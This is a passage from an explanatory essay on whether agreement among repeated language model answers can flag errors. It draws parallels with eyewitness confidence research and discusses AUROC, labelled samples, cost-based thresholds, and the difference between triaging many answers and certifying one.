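Zhang and colleagues report that consistent errors fall only from 7.2% to 5.05% of all rows as the threshold rises from .50 to 1.00, and they conclude that the problem doesn't depend on the threshold. But their formula for multiple-choice questions limits how much the threshold can matter. With four answers, a three-to-one split scores .59 and the next possible score is 1, so every threshold between those two accepts the same sets. A finer measure, with more answers per question, might separate some of these errors from the right answers.

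They also conclude that comparing different models doesn't detect these errors, because the two models often fail together. Both models were wrong on 282 of the 4,264 items they both answered, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent. That expected figure implies that each model made roughly 440 errors, so a second model would miss most errors but could still expose about a third of them.

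### Low correlation, good discrimination

Psychologists who study eyewitnesses have established that a low correlation doesn't always mean that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In their experiments, people watch a staged crime, try to pick the culprit from a lineup and say how confident they are. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reports that early studies mostly found correlations between 0 and .20, and that a 1995 meta-analysis found .41 among witnesses who picked someone. Some courts decided that confidence was uninformative. In 2005, the Georgia Supreme Court advised judges to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty.

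Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed in 1996 that the correlation can be low even when confidence is perfectly calibrated, so that witnesses who say they are 80% confident are right 80% of the time. The correlation also depends on how widely the witnesses' confidence varies. If half of these calibrated witnesses say 60% and half say 80%, the correlation is only .22, the highest possible when the two groups differ so little in accuracy. If half say 10% and half say 90%, it is .80. In both cases, a court could treat each witness's stated confidence as the probability that the witness is right.

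In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, which Wixted and Wells describe, witnesses to a filmed theft had to identify a thief and a waiter, and the correlations between confidence and accuracy were .32 and .36. Yet among those who picked someone, accuracy rose from 26.6% for witnesses who were at most 20% confident to 84.9% for those who were at least 90% confident. Wixted and Wells argue that a court needs the accuracy at each level of confidence, because it knows how confident the witness is and wants to know how likely such a witness is to be right. The correlation instead reflects how much more confident correct witnesses are on average.

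A related measure, diagnosticity, is how much an identification made with a given confidence should change the odds of guilt under Bayes' theorem. *Calibration of Confidence among Eyewitnesses and Earwitnesses* (Olsson and Juslin, 2002) found only a modest relation between diagnosticity and the correlation coefficient.

For language models, AUROC makes the same point. Suppose a measure's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and that right answers score *d* standard deviations higher on average. Then

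AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

r = d√[p(1 − p)] / √[1 + d²p(1 − p)]

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. The AUROC depends only on *d*, but the correlation also depends on the accuracy *p*. If *d* is 1.155, the AUROC is .79 whatever the accuracy. The correlation is .50 for a model that is right half the time, .33 for one that is right 90% of the time, and .11 for one that is right 99% of the time. Judged by its correlation, the measure would seem to work worst for the best model.

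This defence of low correlations doesn't apply to every measure. Consistency has only two values in the financial study's table, so many pairs of right and wrong answers are tied. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is .66, whereas converting the correlation of .30 would give about .79. Calculating the AUROC from the data is safer than converting it from a correlation.

### Why good discrimination doesn't settle one case

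Even with an AUROC of .79, the score of a single response often leaves its correctness in doubt. Under the normal distributions above, a score equal to the average for right answers is only 1.95 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. A response with that score is right 66% of the time if the model's accuracy is 50%, 95% if it is 90%, and 33% if it is 20%. If the model's accuracy is 90%, even a response with the average score for wrong answers is right 82% of the time.

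The probability also depends on what else is known about the question. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, C's consistent answers were right 67% of the time overall, but 85% on the easy questions and 35% on the hard ones. The 67% figure is correct for someone who knows only that the answer is consistent, but misleading for someone who can see that the question is hard or suspects a trap.

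Eyewitness researchers disagree about how far results for groups apply to individual cases. Wixted and Wells consider highly confident identifications very accurate if the police used a fair lineup, ran it so that nobody could influence the witness, and recorded the witness's confidence immediately. Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019), in *Pitfalls in using eyewitness confidence*, accept such claims for groups of identifications but warn that they can mislead about an individual one, partly because police and jurors often can't tell whether the lineup was fair. Similarly, someone reading a language model's answer may know that consistent answers were right 94% of the time in a test, but not whether their own question resembles those in the test.

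The test for consistency can also give different results for the same question. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 80% of the time. Under the rule that at least nine of ten answers must match, it will count as sure in 38% of trials. If it gives that answer 90% of the time, the figure rises to 74%. This random variation largely averages out over thousands of questions, but for a single answer it can determine whether anyone checks it.

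### Labelling a sample

An evaluator who wants to accept some answers without checking them should first measure how often such answers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend doing this on a small labelled sample whenever an evaluator applies a consistency filter to a new field.

The sample should be a random selection of the questions the model will receive in use, answered by the same version of the model with the same prompt, temperature and number of repetitions. Two hundred different questions are much better than 20 questions in ten wordings each, for the same reason that the financial study's rows overstate its size. The people who label the answers shouldn't see the consistency scores, because knowing that the model gave the same answer ten times could sway them in doubtful cases. They should also label some of the inconsistent answers. Otherwise, the evaluator can calculate the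 error rate among accepted answers but not the share of all errors that were accepted.

A sample of 200 gives only rough figures. If it resembled the financial study, about 179 answers would be consistent, with 10 of them wrong, and 21 would be less consistent, with 7 of them wrong. The Wilson interval for the accepted set's error rate would be 3% to 10%. The accepted set would contain 10 of the 17 errors, or 59%, with an interval from 36% to 78%.

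### Choosing a threshold by the cost of errors

Whether to accept an answer depends on what a mistake would cost. If a check always finds the mistake, it is worth making when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a check

If a check costs $5 and an undetected error costs $50, the evaluator should check every answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. In the financial study, this means checking the less consistent answers and accepting the rest. For 1,000 answers, the checks would cost about $510 and the remaining errors about $2,620, a total of $3,130. Accepting everything would cost about $4,350 and checking everything $5,000.

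With error rates of 5.8% and 33.7%, filtering by consistency saves money only if an error costs between about 3 and 17 times as much as a check. Below that range it is cheapest to accept everything, and above it to check everything. For model C, with a correlation of .15, the range is much narrower, from about 2.0 to 2.8 times.

The same calculation can help choose between models. On MedQA, the best small model overall, medllama3-v20, gave sure answers to 96% of the questions at its lowest temperature, and 24 answers per 100 questions were sure but wrong. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B at temperature 0.7 gave sure answers to only 60%, and 13 per 100 questions were sure but wrong. Pinhanez and colleagues suggest that the second model would be the better choice where correctness matters most. It leaves 36 more questions per 100 for people to answer and makes 11 fewer undetected errors, so it is preferable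 if avoiding one error is worth more than about 3.3 extra checks.

An evaluator who measures agreement among ten samples has few thresholds to choose from. If the error rate is too high even among answers with full agreement, no threshold will make the accepted set safe enough. The evaluator then needs a different measure or has to check every answer.

### Testing the accepted set on fresh labels

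The threshold that looks best on the labelled sample does so partly by luck, as does the best of ten measures. If ten filters all have a true error rate of 5% and the evaluator tests each on its own 100 accepted answers, the best one will show an error rate of only about 2% on average. The gap is smaller if all ten are tested on the same answers. The evaluator should therefore fix the threshold first, then label new answers to estimate its error rate.

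The report should give the error rate in the accepted set with a confidence interval, the share of answers accepted, and the share of all errors that the accepted set contains, because one of these can look good while another is bad. A filter that accepts 2% of the answers may have a very low error rate but save almost no work. If a filter accepts 98%, its error rate may be low just because the model is accurate, even though it accepts nearly all of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues also propose reporting the error rate and the share of all errors that are accepted, as well as the share of accepted errors in which every variant gets the same wrong answer.

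Even if 100 accepted answers are all right, the filter's true error rate could still be about 3%, since a filter with that rate would produce 100 right answers in a row about 5% of the time. After *n* answers without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 labelled answers without an error, and below 0.1% takes about 3,000. These limits assume that the answers are independent and that the answer key is correct.

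### Repeating the test when something changes

The error rate at a given level of consistency can change with a model's version or settings. When Pinhanez and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 on MMLU-Redux, the share of questions that Llama 3 8B answered consistently across ten draws fell from 53% to 11%, and the share of those consistent answers that were right rose from 81% to 94%. Consistency was a stricter test at the higher temperature because only the most probable answers still recurred consistently.

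On the medical questions, a higher temperature often made sure answers less reliable. BioMistral-7B's sure answers were right 34% of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 20% at 1.0. An evaluator who raised the temperature because it had helped on the general-knowledge questions would have accepted a less accurate set of answers from this model.

The results can also change with the type of task. *Realism of confidence in witness identification of faces and voices*, a thesis, reports that confidence can be well calibrated and diagnostic when witnesses identify a person by sight. When they identified voices, they were overconfident and their confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy, even in easy tasks. Error rates for language models' consistent answers also vary widely. Consistent answers to the financial questions were wrong 5.8% of the time, while Ding found that 48% of GPT-4.1's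 high-agreement answers to science questions were wrong.

After a change, the evaluator can start by labelling a small new sample of accepted answers and comparing it with the old results. This will reveal a large rise in the error rate but not a small one. If the true rate has risen from 5% to 20%, a sample of 50 will contain about ten errors instead of two or three. A rise from 5% to 7% would add only one error on average, too few to distinguish from chance.

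### Sorting many answers and certifying one

Sorting answers for review is easier than certifying that one of them is right. If C's within-model correlation is .15, a reviewer who checks 100 of its inconsistent answers finds about 51 errors, compared with 40 among 100 answers chosen at random. The reviewer doesn't need to know the exact error rates, and a few badly ranked answers do little harm.

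Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) measured this benefit for medical tasks in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. They drew ten answers per question from open models and used disagreement among them to detect errors. The AUROC ranged from .73 on questions about long patient records to .56 on decisions about emergency patients. Discarding the half of the answers with the most disagreement raised accuracy on the rest by 10.2 points in the first task and 4.3 in the second. Taking a majority vote over the same ten answers raised accuracy by only 0.15 points, so the samples were far more useful for finding doubtful answers than for improving them.

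The difference between the two tasks depended on how consistently the models repeated their mistakes. On the patient records, agreement averaged .94 for right answers and .77 for wrong ones. On the emergency decisions, it averaged .83 and .79, so the models repeated their errors almost as reliably as their correct answers. Eryılmaz and colleagues conclude that disagreement can help decide which answers to check first but should never be used to certify that an answer is correct.

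Certifying an answer requires that the error rate among accepted answers be low enough for the purpose, and that the answer be typical of those in the test. Labels can establish that the error rate is low enough across a large set, so a company might reasonably accept 1,000 consistent answers if it can tolerate about 60 errors. A patient or an investor can't tell from that rate whether their own answer is one of the 60, and asking the model again is unlikely to help if it has already given the same answer ten times. Certifying that one answer requires evidence about the answer itself, such as a source that confirms it or a calculation that someone has redone.
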